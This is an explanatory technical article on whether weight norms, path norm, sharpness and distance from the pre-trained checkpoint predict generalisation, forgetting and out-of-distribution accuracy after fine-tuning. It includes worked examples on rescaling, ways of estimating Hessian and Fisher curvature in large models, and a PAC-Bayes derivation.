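# Sharpness, weight norms and distance travelled as predictors of generalisation after fine-tuning

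## What do these measures predict, and when are they taken?

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. Developers now usually pre-train a network on a very large, general dataset, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a new, usually smaller dataset for a narrower purpose. One pre-trained network can become many different fine-tuned ones, depending on the data, the size of the steps and the length of the run, and some of these turn out much better than others. Researchers have proposed predicting which ones will be better from the size of the weights, the steepness of the loss around them, and how far fine-tuning moved them.

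### Training, fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning starts from a model's saved pre-trained weights, called the pre-trained checkpoint. Pre-training uses far more data than fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B's successor for mathematics on 20,000 examples.

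Both stages work by lowering a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are wrong. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. At each step the training program works out which small change of the weights would lower the loss fastest and moves the weights that way; the learning rate sets the size of the move. The training loss is the average loss over the training examples, and the test loss is the average over examples that the developer held back. The test loss is the better guide to how the network will do on new data. A low training loss does not guarantee good results on new data. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained about 2,000 image classifiers to nearly the same very low training loss, but they still varied widely in how much worse they did on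 unseen images than on training images. Developers commonly hold back a further portion, the validation set, for choosing between settings, so that the test data stay untouched until the end.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new task produces another complete copy of the network. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer numbers. Most of a network's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes these matrices and, for each one selected for adaptation, trains two narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as the original and is added to it. For a matrix of 12,288 by 12,288 numbers, the size found in the language model GPT-3, an adapter of rank 4 (the rank is the length of the narrow side) has about 98,000 trainable numbers instead of 151 million. One of the two narrow matrices starts at zero, so training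 begins at the checkpoint. After training, the developer can add the product to the frozen weights, so weight norm and distance travelled are as well defined for an adapter as for full fine-tuning.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that in the usual low-rank settings, LoRA learned less programming and mathematics than full fine-tuning but kept more of the network's earlier abilities. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* later reported that LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that the adapters cover all the weight matrices and the learning rate suits them.

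### The measures in words

A model's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The weight norm is the distance of that point from the origin, where every weight is zero. Distance travelled is the straight-line distance from the pre-trained checkpoint to the fine-tuned weights. The name is slightly misleading, because the distance is short even if the weights moved far from the checkpoint during training and then came back.

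Path norm depends on how the network's weights are connected. A signal can reach the output along many routes, each passing through one weight per layer. Path norm multiplies the sizes of the weights along each route and adds up the products, so a large weight counts for little if the weights after it are close to zero.

Measuring sharpness requires data as well as weights. Training usually ends near a minimum of the loss, and sharpness is how much the loss rises when the weights are perturbed slightly from there. If it rises little, the minimum is flat. The perturbation may be random or the most harmful of a given size, and Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, show on a simple model that these two versions can rank the same networks differently. Sharpness also depends on the examples used to compute the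 loss. Around the same checkpoint, the loss can be flat on the pre-training data and steep on the fine-tuning data, so a statement about sharpness is incomplete unless it specifies the dataset.

### Three outcomes under one name

Studies use the word "generalisation" for at least three different things. The most familiar is performance on unseen examples of the fine-tuning task. Some studies record accuracy, and others record the generalisation gap, which is the loss or error on unseen data minus that on the training data. The two can rank networks differently. Suppose network A gets 99% of its training examples and 90% of its test examples right, and network B gets 80% and 76%. Network B has the smaller gap, 4 points against 9, but is the worse classifier. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* that picking the run with the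 smallest gap on their benchmark can favour one that is less accurate on both training and test images. The rankings agree if all the networks fit their training data equally well, as Jiang and colleagues arranged, but practical fine-tuning often stops well short of a perfect fit.

Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data that differ systematically from the fine-tuning data while the task stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on photographs may be tested on sketches of the same objects. High accuracy on ordinary test data does not guarantee high out-of-distribution accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues used 100 copies of BERT, a language model, which other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed and scored almost the same on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 5%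 to 55% on one group of sentence pairs from HANS, a test designed to detect shortcuts such as counting shared words.

Retention concerns abilities unrelated to the fine-tuning task. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, define it by comparing the loss on data outside the fine-tuning task before and after fine-tuning. If the loss is much higher afterwards, the network has undergone catastrophic forgetting. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the loss on held-out pre-training data in most of their experiments. For publicly released models, Springer and colleagues use ten standard benchmarks.

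Rofin and colleagues and Springer and colleagues use "OOD" (out-of-distribution) for any task other than the fine-tuning task, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues use it for shifted versions of the fine-tuning task itself. Two papers can therefore report opposite findings about sharpness and "OOD performance" without contradicting each other. It is safer to use "out-of-distribution" only for the shifted task and to call the loss of other abilities "forgetting".

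There is no reason to expect one measure to predict all three outcomes. A run that never leaves the checkpoint has travelled zero distance and forgotten nothing, but it has also learned nothing. Distance might therefore track forgetting closely but predict accuracy on the new task poorly. Li and colleagues compared six kinds of adapter and found that similar task scores can go with quite different amounts of forgetting. For this reason, Watts and colleagues fine-tune each checkpoint under many settings and compare forgetting among runs that reached the same loss on the new task.

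How well sharpness predicts generalisation depends on which outcome is measured. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuned copies of CLIP, an image network pre-trained on captioned pictures. Sharpness did not identify the most accurate copies, and flatter copies tended to do worse on shifted images. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) later reported a strong correlation for CLIP networks fine-tuned in the same way, but it used a new definition of sharpness and measured the generalisation gap instead of test error.

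### Before, during or after fine-tuning

A team with several checkpoints to choose from would like to know which one to fine-tune. Weight norm, path norm and sharpness are all available at that moment, since they need only the checkpoint and, for sharpness, some data. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, set out the practical case. Fine-tuning many checkpoints is expensive, the pre-training of the largest models can last months, and a dependable indicator would let a team change course or abandon a poor run early. (Their own candidates were of another kind: perplexity, which is a rescaled form of the loss, and the model's score when the prompt contains at most a few worked examples.)

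Distance travelled can only be measured after fine-tuning has moved the weights. The same is true of directional sharpness, the curvature of the loss along one direction, if that direction is the one in which fine-tuning moves the weights. Watts and colleagues point out that people who pre-train a network may not know the later task, and that even if they do, they may not know the direction. Whoever pre-trains the network then has to lower sharpness in general and hope that this also lowers it along the direction that matters.

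The distance can be computed only once the fine-tuned network exists, and that network can also be tested directly on a validation set. The set can be small, since 400 labelled examples estimate a true accuracy of 90% with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If a measure takes longer to compute than accuracy on those 400 examples and ranks the networks less reliably, it has little practical value for choosing among finished runs on the fine-tuning task.

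A predictor that needs no labelled test data is more useful when labels are scarce, because every example in the validation set is one fewer for training. It is also more useful when the data the network will be used on do not exist yet or have not been labelled. Nakai and colleagues accordingly compute all their measures from the original training images, before looking at any results on the corrupted ones. Forgetting is even harder to test directly, because a large language model has more abilities than any benchmark suite covers. There is also a scientific motive, since a quantity that tracked test error across many ways of training would be a clue to why networks generalise, and perhaps something that better training methods could target. Jiang and colleagues therefore allow a measure to depend on the trained network, the training method and the training data, but never on a validation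 set.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call measures of trained networks "post-mortem" and doubt that many of them meet this scientific aim, because small changes to training that hardly affect test error can reverse a measure's trend.

The measures can also be taken during fine-tuning, between the checkpoint and the finished network. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) runs the first 100 steps of fine-tuning as a probe and records how far the weights have moved and how much the loss changes under a perturbation. It uses these two measures, with 22 other features of the data and the probe, to predict the score of the full run. In the paper's example, ten candidate runs, six of which would fail, take about 30 hours of GPU time without screening and 18.7 hours with it.

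### One checkpoint or several

A claim such as "flatter networks do better" also depends on which networks the researchers compare. Many studies start every run from the same checkpoint and vary only the fine-tuning. For example, the 71 CLIP runs all started from one set of pre-trained weights but used randomly chosen learning rates, durations and other settings. Any measure of the checkpoint has the same value for all 71 runs, so only measures of the finished networks can rank them.

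Other studies fine-tune several different checkpoints. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from successive stages in the pre-training of OLMo-1B, an open language model. Zeng and colleagues produced 50 versions of a model with one billion weights by changing the pre-training data and objective. The norm or sharpness of the starting checkpoint can help predict the outcome in such studies, but the checkpoints also differ in other ways. The public OLMo checkpoints differed in both the amount of pre-training and the learning rate at the time they were saved. To remove the difference in learning rate, Springer and colleagues pre-trained small networks and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of each run.

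A measure's success in one of these comparisons does not carry over to the other. Among runs from one checkpoint, a high learning rate might both increase the distance travelled and lower the accuracy, which would make distance look like a good predictor. When different checkpoints are all fine-tuned at the same learning rate, differences in learning rate cannot produce that correlation.

### Rank correlation

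Most studies score a measure by how well it orders a set of networks, and the usual score is Kendall's rank correlation. Take four invented runs from one checkpoint:

| Run | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 8% |
| B | 0.2 | 9% |
| C | 0.3 | 12% |
| D | 0.4 | 11% |

Four runs make six pairs. In five of them, all but C and D, the sharper network has the higher error. Kendall's coefficient is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the number of pairs, which here gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. It is 1 if every pair is correctly ordered, −1 if every pair is wrongly ordered, and around 0 if the measure is unrelated to the outcome. Using accuracy instead of error as the outcome reverses the sign, so the same four runs give −0.67.

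A Kendall coefficient of 0.67 from four networks is weak evidence. Four of the 24 possible orders have at most one pair wrong, so a measure that ordered the networks at random would score 0.67 or higher one time in six. Larger sets are more informative. Zeng and colleagues compare 50 models, which form 1,225 pairs, and report the share of pairs in the right order. If there are no ties, doubling that share and subtracting one gives Kendall's coefficient, so 75% corresponds to 0.5 and 50%, the share expected by chance, corresponds to 0.

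The coefficient ignores the size of the differences, so misordering two nearly equal networks counts as much as misordering the best and the worst. A measure can also score well for the wrong reason. Jiang and colleagues consider a hypothetical measure that depends only on a network's depth (its number of layers) and orders networks of equal depth at random. It would score 0.362 across their whole collection, because depth had a strong effect on the generalisation gap. They therefore also compute the coefficient within small groups of networks that differ in a single setting, then average over the groups and settings. The depth-only measure falls to 0.11 on this stricter score.

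## How are the measures computed, and what does rescaling the weights do to them?

We can compute every measure by hand for a network with two weights, a and b, and output f(x) = abx. Suppose the only training example is the input 1 with the desired output 1, and the loss is L = ½(ab − 1)². Any two weights whose product is 1 fit the example perfectly. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both do, and they give the same output for every input, so their test error is the same. Any difference in a measure between these two pairs is therefore unrelated to test error.

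### The formulas

Let w stand for the list of all n weights. The weight norm is

‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

The Frobenius norm of a weight matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Distance travelled is ‖w − w⁰‖, where w⁰ is the pre-trained checkpoint. Researchers often compute it layer by layer, as the Frobenius norm of the change in each layer's weights. The squares of the layerwise distances add up to the square of the total distance, so the total can be recovered from them.

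Jiang and colleagues compute the squared path norm by squaring every weight, running the network once on an input of all ones, and adding up the outputs. For the two-weight network this gives a²b². The method suits networks whose output is a sum over fixed paths. It does not apply directly to the attention layers of a language model, because they multiply signals by one another.

Sharpness is computed from the Hessian H, the n-by-n matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one of them. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. When ab = 1, the Hessian of the two-weight network has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²). Its eigenvalues are a² + b² and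 0, and the 0 is the curvature along the direction in which ab stays equal to 1.

The Hessian describes the loss only very close to w. Two other definitions use perturbations δ of a chosen radius ρ:

- Average-case sharpness is the mean of L(w + δ) − L(w) when each entry of δ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ.
- Worst-case sharpness is the largest value of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

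At a minimum of the loss, as ρ shrinks, the average-case version approaches ½ρ² tr(H) and the worst-case version approaches ½ρ² λmax. The same ρ gives a much larger perturbation in the average-case version, because Gaussian noise on n weights has a total length of about ρ√n, which for a billion weights is more than 30,000 times ρ.

The table gives all the measures at both points, with ρ = 0.1. Its last two rows show adaptive sharpness, which scales each weight's perturbation by that weight's size.

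| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weight norm, a² + b² | 2 | 100.01 |
| Distance from (1, 1) | 0 | 9.04 |
| Squared path norm, a²b² | 1 | 1 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Average-case sharpness | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.011 | 0.500 |
| Adaptive average-case sharpness | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Adaptive worst-case sharpness | 0.011 | 0.011 |

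The squared norm, trace and largest eigenvalue coincide only because this network is so simple. Distance changes even if we rescale both endpoints together. The move from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) has length 0.1. If we multiply a by 10 and divide b by 10 at both endpoints, the move becomes (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.1), which has length 1, although the network computes the same function at each endpoint as before.

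### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed that the same thing happens in realistic networks. Many networks use rectifiers, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying the weights entering a rectifier by a positive number α also multiplies its output by α. Dividing the outgoing weights by α cancels the change, so the network computes exactly the same function.

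Rescaling does change the Hessian. It divides the entries for pairs of weights in the first layer by α² and multiplies those for pairs in the second layer by α². With α = 10, the Hessian at (1, 1) changes from rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) to rows (0.01, 1) and (1, 100). Dinh and colleagues prove that for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, some rescaling makes the largest eigenvalue as large as one likes. Any network that generalises well can therefore be rescaled into an extremely sharp one that generalises equally well.

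An older definition measures flatness as the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low. Dinh and colleagues show that this volume is infinite for every minimum of such a network with non-zero layers, so it cannot be used to rank the minima. In the two-weight network, the region where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1 is a valley that narrows but never ends, and its area is infinite.

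These proofs show how the measures can behave, but they don't establish which minima training reaches. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps never changes a² − b². That quantity is 0 at (1, 1) and 99.99 at (10, 0.1), so no such run leads from one point to the other. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same checkpoint inherit much of its balance between layers, so the rescaling objection is weaker for them than for checkpoints from different pre-training runs.

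Rescaling also affects further training. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable near a minimum when its learning rate exceeds 2/λmax, which is 1 at (1, 1) but 0.02 at (10, 0.1). *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that rescaling a network can produce gradients so large that training jumps to a different function. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate regardless of gradient size. Increasing both weights by 0.01 changes the product ab by about 0.02 at (1, 1) and by about 0.10 at (10, 0.1).

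The objection is therefore strongest when researchers use sharpness to predict the test error of a finished network, since rescaling cannot affect that error. It is weaker when they use the sharpness of a checkpoint to predict how fine-tuning will go. Two checkpoints that make identical predictions can respond differently to the same fine-tuning, and a measure unaffected by rescaling would not capture this difference.

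### Adaptive sharpness

To remedy this, *ASAM* (Kwon et al., 2021) perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. In the worst-case version, the limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ becomes ‖δ/|w|‖ ≤ ρ, where each entry of δ is divided by the absolute value of its weight. The allowed perturbations then fill an ellipsoid instead of a sphere (*SAMSON*, 2022), so large weights can move further than small ones. In the average-case version, the noise on weight wᵢ has standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|.

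Limiting each perturbation to a fraction of its weight answers Dinh and colleagues' objection, as a substitution shows. Suppose multiplying each weight wᵢ by a number cᵢ leaves the function unchanged. If a perturbation δᵢ is allowed around the old weight, then cᵢδᵢ is allowed around the new one, because it is the same fraction of its weight. The perturbed weights cᵢ(wᵢ + δᵢ) give the same function as wᵢ + δᵢ, and so the same loss. The two sets of losses therefore match one for one and have the same maximum and average. In the two-weight network, changing a by 5% and b by 3% multiplies the output by 1.05 × 1.03 both before and after rescaling.

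Andriushchenko and colleagues checked which rescalings this covers in two common types of image network. ResNets use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales signals to a standard mean and spread before applying a learned scale. Multiplying the weights just before this step by any positive number doesn't change the output, so nothing else needs to be divided to compensate. A positive factor can also be moved from the learned scale to the weights after the next rectifier without changing the output. Neither rescaling changes adaptive sharpness.

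Vision transformers, which share most of their design with language models, allow four kinds of rescaling. A factor can move between a normalisation layer and the linear layer after it, between the query and key matrices of an attention head, or between the two linear layers of a block. A linear layer that feeds directly into normalisation can also be rescaled freely. Moving a factor between the two linear layers of a block preserves the network's output only approximately, because transformers often put a smooth function called GELU between them, which, unlike a rectifier, does not scale exactly with its input.

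Attention has more symmetries than these. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out that the query matrix of a head can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the key matrix is multiplied by a matching inverse. Elementwise adaptive sharpness accounts for this only when the matrix just rescales each coordinate. For example, a tiny head might have query and key weights that are both (1, 0), output their inner product, 1, and have a loss of half the squared difference between the output and a target of 1. Rotating both weight vectors by 45 degrees changes each to (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the inner product at 1. The ordinary Hessian trace stays at 2, but the adaptive trace, which multiplies each diagonal entry by the square of its weight, falls from 2 to 1. Adaptive sharpness therefore removes the dependence on coordinate scaling but introduces a dependence on rotation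 that the ordinary trace does not have.

Other methods also remove the dependence on rescaling. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) takes the smallest Hessian trace among all rescaled versions of a network, which is 2 for both points of the example. A more general approach replaces ordinary distance in weight space with a distance that changes with the coordinates. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) shows that measures become independent of the coordinates if this distance is stated explicitly and converted correctly. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) builds such a measure from the Fisher information, which describes how much the network's predictions change when the weights move. The resulting distance is zero along directions that leave the function unchanged, a difficulty Dinh and colleagues had already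 noted.

### The scale of the outputs

Adaptive sharpness still depends on how large the outputs are. A classifier produces one score, or logit, per class and turns the scores into probabilities. Once it gets every training example right, multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 makes it more confident without changing any decision. As the constant grows, both the loss and the sharpness fall towards zero.

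A classifier with one weight and two classes shows the size of the effect. If its logits for a training example are 1 and −1, the adaptive curvature (the second derivative of the loss times the squared weight) is 0.42. Making the weight five times larger changes the logits to 5 and −5 and lowers the adaptive curvature to 0.0045. The second classifier appears about 90 times flatter but has the same accuracy.

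Andriushchenko and colleagues divide each example's logits by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss. This logit normalisation, which they take from Tsuzuku and colleagues, turns both pairs of logits into 1 and −1, so the difference in sharpness disappears.

Normalisation makes sense if the outcome of interest is classification error, but it discards a real difference between the networks if the outcome is a language model's test loss. Moving a factor between layers leaves the function unchanged, but scaling the logits changes the predicted probabilities and therefore the test loss.

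### Estimating sharpness in large models

The Hessian H of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. A program can multiply H by a vector v without building H, by computing the gradient, taking its inner product with v and differentiating again. Each Hessian-vector product takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H until it points in the direction of greatest curvature. To estimate the trace, the program fills v with random entries of +1 or −1 and averages the inner product of v and Hv over many draws. At (1, 1) in the example, each draw gives either 4 or 0, and the average is close to the true trace of 2.

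Power iteration and related methods scale poorly, according to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026). They can need hundreds of iterations and may fail to converge. They also need second derivatives, which fast attention code such as Flash Attention usually doesn't provide. For these reasons, most studies of the largest eigenvalue have used networks of around 10 million weights.

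Kalra and colleagues propose critical sharpness, a measure that takes less compute. It equals 2/ηc, where ηc is the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss. Their program doubles or halves a trial learning rate until it has bracketed ηc, then narrows the bracket by repeated halving. The number of forward passes (runs of the network without computing gradients) needed for the first measurement depends on the initial guess, but later measurements take five or six. The group applied the method to models with up to 7 billion weights. The program can also take the step direction from one dataset and measure the loss on another, for example to find how large a fine-tuning step can be before it raises the pre-training loss.

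Critical sharpness approximates directional sharpness. The curvature along a unit vector u is the inner product of u and Hu. For plain gradient descent, directional sharpness is this curvature along the gradient, and it cannot exceed λmax. When Kalra and colleagues trained small image networks on all the data at once, λmax rose steadily from the start, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped. Critical sharpness also depends on the optimiser used to compute the step, and it is undefined at an exact minimum, where the gradient is zero and gives no direction.

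A third approach adds random noise to the weights and records how much the predictions change. Rofin and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to every weight of a language model. They compare the next-token predictions with and without noise using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They use a 4,000-item sample of the Pile, a public text collection, and average over ten draws of noise per batch. The method needs only forward passes and no labels.

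They checked the estimate against the true largest eigenvalue only for Pythia-14m, which has 14 million weights. The two followed each other closely through pre-training, but they may not agree in other models, because random noise measures the average curvature over all directions, not the curvature in the steepest one. The noise is also the same size for every weight, so rescaling the weights changes the estimate. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart. Rounding would erase most noise of size 10⁻⁵, so the perturbed weights need a more precise format.

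The Fisher trace can be computed without second derivatives or noise. To estimate it for a language model, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, run the model on a text up to some position, draw the next token at random from the model's own predicted probabilities, and compute the gradient of that token's log-probability. The Fisher trace is the average squared length of this gradient. They use four positions in each of 16 examples, which takes 64 backward passes (gradient computations) per model.

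The link to the Hessian follows from the fact that probabilities sum to 1. Let pₖ be the predicted probability of token k. The second derivative of −log pₖ is the sum of two terms. The first is minus the second derivative of pₖ, divided by pₖ, and the second is the outer product of the gradient of log pₖ with itself. Averaging over tokens drawn from the model weights each token by pₖ, which cancels the division in the first term. The first term then averages to minus the second derivative of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1, so only the average of the outer products is left.

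The Hessian of the actual loss, however, averages over the tokens in the data. The two averages agree if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the data. O'Neill and colleagues note that pre-trained models are far from matching them on a new task, so there the Fisher trace is a separate measure rather than an estimate of the Hessian trace. It is closely related to the noise method, because for small noise of standard deviation σ, the expected divergence is ½σ² times the Fisher trace.

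Two programming shortcuts give wrong estimates of the Fisher trace. The first is using the correct token from the data instead of drawing one from the model. A network that fits its data perfectly then has a zero gradient, so the estimate is 0 however sharp the minimum is. The second is squaring the average gradient of a batch of 16 instead of averaging the 16 squared gradients, which makes the result about 16 times too small. Even a correctly computed Fisher trace changes when the weights are rescaled, from 2 to 100.01 in the two-weight network.

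### Radius, data and batch size

Sharpness computed with a small radius ρ measures the curvature of the loss, while sharpness computed with a large radius also reflects the shape of the loss further away. For the two-weight network, the adaptive average-case sharpness is ρ² + ½ρ⁴, and curvature accounts only for the first term. The second term adds 0.5% at ρ = 0.1 and 50% at ρ = 1. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) computes both kinds of measure and finds that how well they explain generalisation can differ substantially.

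Jiang and colleagues search for the largest noise level σ at which the average training error stays within 10%, rather than fixing the radius, and use 1/σ² as the measure of sharpness. They search by repeatedly halving an interval, which works only if more noise always increases the error. They found this to be true of almost all their networks.

Computing worst-case sharpness requires searching for the perturbation that raises the loss most. Andriushchenko and colleagues use Auto-PGD, a method that follows the gradient to increase the loss and adjusts its step size automatically. About 20 steps are usually enough, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. Stopping the search too early makes the network look flatter than it is.

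Worst-case sharpness is also hard to interpret if training stopped before reaching a minimum, as fine-tuning often does. The worst perturbation then follows the slope. At (1, 1.5) in the two-weight network, with ρ = 0.01, the slope raises the loss by about 0.009, and the largest curvature could add only 0.0002. At such a point, worst-case sharpness almost entirely measures the gradient's length. Average-case sharpness avoids this problem because random steps uphill and downhill cancel.

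Batch size also affects worst-case sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues find the worst perturbation separately for each batch of 256 examples and average the results. Smaller batches give higher values, because a perturbation chosen for a few examples can raise their loss more than one chosen for all the examples at once. For average-case sharpness, batch size affects only the sampling error.

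The studies also use different examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues use training images without random cropping or other alterations, Rofin and colleagues use general text of the kind seen in pre-training, and O'Neill and colleagues use held-out examples of the fine-tuning task. Their numbers are therefore not directly comparable.

### Adapters

When a developer fine-tunes with LoRA, only the two narrow matrices of each adapter change. O'Neill and colleagues compute the Fisher trace over these matrices alone and describe the result as the curvature of a subspace, so it excludes any curvature in the frozen directions. In the two-weight network at (10, 0.1), the curvature is 0.01 if only a can move and 100 if only b can. A low value for an adapter therefore does not show that the whole network is at a flat minimum, and comparing it with the value for a fully fine-tuned network would be misleading.

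Adapters also bring back the rescaling problem. An adapter adds the product BA to a frozen matrix, and multiplying B by 10 while dividing A by 10 leaves that product unchanged. This rescaling changes the trace over the entries of A and B, but not the merged network's weight norm or distance travelled.

The problem is most visible at the start of fine-tuning, when B is zero and A is random. Changing A then has no effect on the output, so the whole trace comes from B and grows with the square of A's size. Doubling the random starting values of A would quadruple the measured sharpness of the same checkpoint. When comparing checkpoints by sharpness, it is safer to perturb the full weights, or at least to use the same starting values of A for all of them.

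## Why should short distances and flat minima limit overfitting?

A network overfits when it does much better on its training examples than on new ones. Fine-tuning is prone to this, because a network with millions of weights can memorise a few thousand examples. Much of the theoretical case for short distances and flat minima rests on PAC-Bayes bounds. These guarantees apply to networks with random noise in their weights, and they hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) recommended the PAC-Bayes approach over sharpness alone, because small networks could be flatter when trained on random labels than on true ones.

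### The PAC-Bayes argument

Take a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, and n training examples drawn independently from the same source as the future data. For a network with weights w, let Δ(w) be the expected loss on new data minus the average training loss. The argument has five steps.

1. Fix w before seeing the data. The training loss is then an average of n independent values, so Δ is usually no larger than about 1/√n. A result that Andreas Maurer published in 2004 implies that exp(2nΔ²), averaged over all possible training sets, is at most 2√n.
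2. Choose a probability distribution P over weights, again before seeing the data. Step 1 holds for every w that P can produce, so the average over both P and the training sets is also at most 2√n.
3. A positive quantity exceeds 20 times its average at most 5% of the time. With probability at least 95%, the training set is therefore one for which the average of exp(2nΔ²) over P is at most 2√n/0.05.
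4. Now look at the data and choose any second distribution, Q. The average of a quantity under Q is never more than the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under P. The average of 2nΔ² under Q is therefore at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/0.05).
5. Divide by 2n and take the square root.

The result is

expected loss under Q ≤ training loss under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/0.05)) / (2n)).

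The square root, called the gap term below, limits how much worse the noisy network can do on new data than on the training data. It grows as Q moves away from P. Researchers call P the prior and Q the posterior, but *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that Q need not be a posterior in the Bayesian sense. The bound holds for every Q at once, so it applies whatever training method produced the weights.

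### How distance and sharpness enter

For fine-tuning, centre P on the checkpoint w⁰ and Q on the fine-tuned weights w, and in both cases add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every weight. At a point z, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is (‖z − w⁰‖² − ‖z − w‖²)/(2s²). If z = w + e, where e is the noise, the bracket equals ‖w − w⁰‖² plus twice the inner product of e and w − w⁰. That inner product averages to zero, which leaves

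KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w⁰‖² / (2s²).

The divergence is the squared distance travelled, measured in units of the noise. With n = 10,000 examples, the logarithm in the gap term is only 8.3, so the distance and the noise width decide the result:

| Distance travelled | Noise width s | KL | Gap term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 800 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 3,200 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 20,000 | 1.00 |

A gap term of 1.00 is uninformative, because the gap cannot exceed 1 when the loss lies between 0 and 1. Theorists call such a bound vacuous.

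More noise makes the gap term smaller but raises the training loss under Q. This rise is the average-case sharpness, which is about ½s² tr(H) at a minimum. If the Hessian trace is 80, noise of width 0.05 gives a sharpness term of 0.10 and a gap term of 0.20, for a total of 0.30. Doubling the width to 0.1 lowers the gap term to 0.10 but raises the sharpness term to 0.40, for a total of 0.50. Halving it to 0.025 gives a gap term of 0.40 and a sharpness term of 0.025, for a total of 0.425. The best width for this network is therefore about 0.05. For a network with a trace of 10,000 that travelled the same distance, the best width is 0.01, which gives a gap term of 1.00 and a sharpness term of 0.50. A flat minimum helps because it allows wider noise for the same rise in training loss, which makes the gap term smaller for a given distance.

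With the best width s, the total is roughly proportional to the cube root of tr(H) × distance² / n, so halving the distance has the same effect as quartering the trace. Strictly, s must also be chosen before seeing the data, but selecting it from 100 candidates fixed in advance adds only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to the KL.

Weight norm enters the same formula if P is centred on zero instead of the checkpoint. A network with a norm of 40 would then have a gap term of 4.0 at s = 0.05, even if fine-tuning had moved it by only 2. This is the main theoretical reason to prefer distance from the checkpoint over weight norm.

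### The checkpoint must not depend on the fine-tuning data

Step 2 fails if P depends on the examples in the training loss. Suppose the pre-training data already contained all 10,000 fine-tuning examples and the checkpoint had memorised them. Fine-tuning would leave the weights almost unchanged, and the distance and training error would be close to zero. If the minimum were also flat, the formula would give a gap of at most 0.02, even for a network that got half of all new examples wrong. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020) attach the same condition to their bound in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*. The condition is hard to verify for language models because their pre-training text comes largely from the web, where copies of many public datasets circulate.

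Using the fine-tuning data to choose between checkpoints is a smaller problem. Allowing for a choice among 1,000 checkpoints adds ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to the KL, which is small compared with 800.

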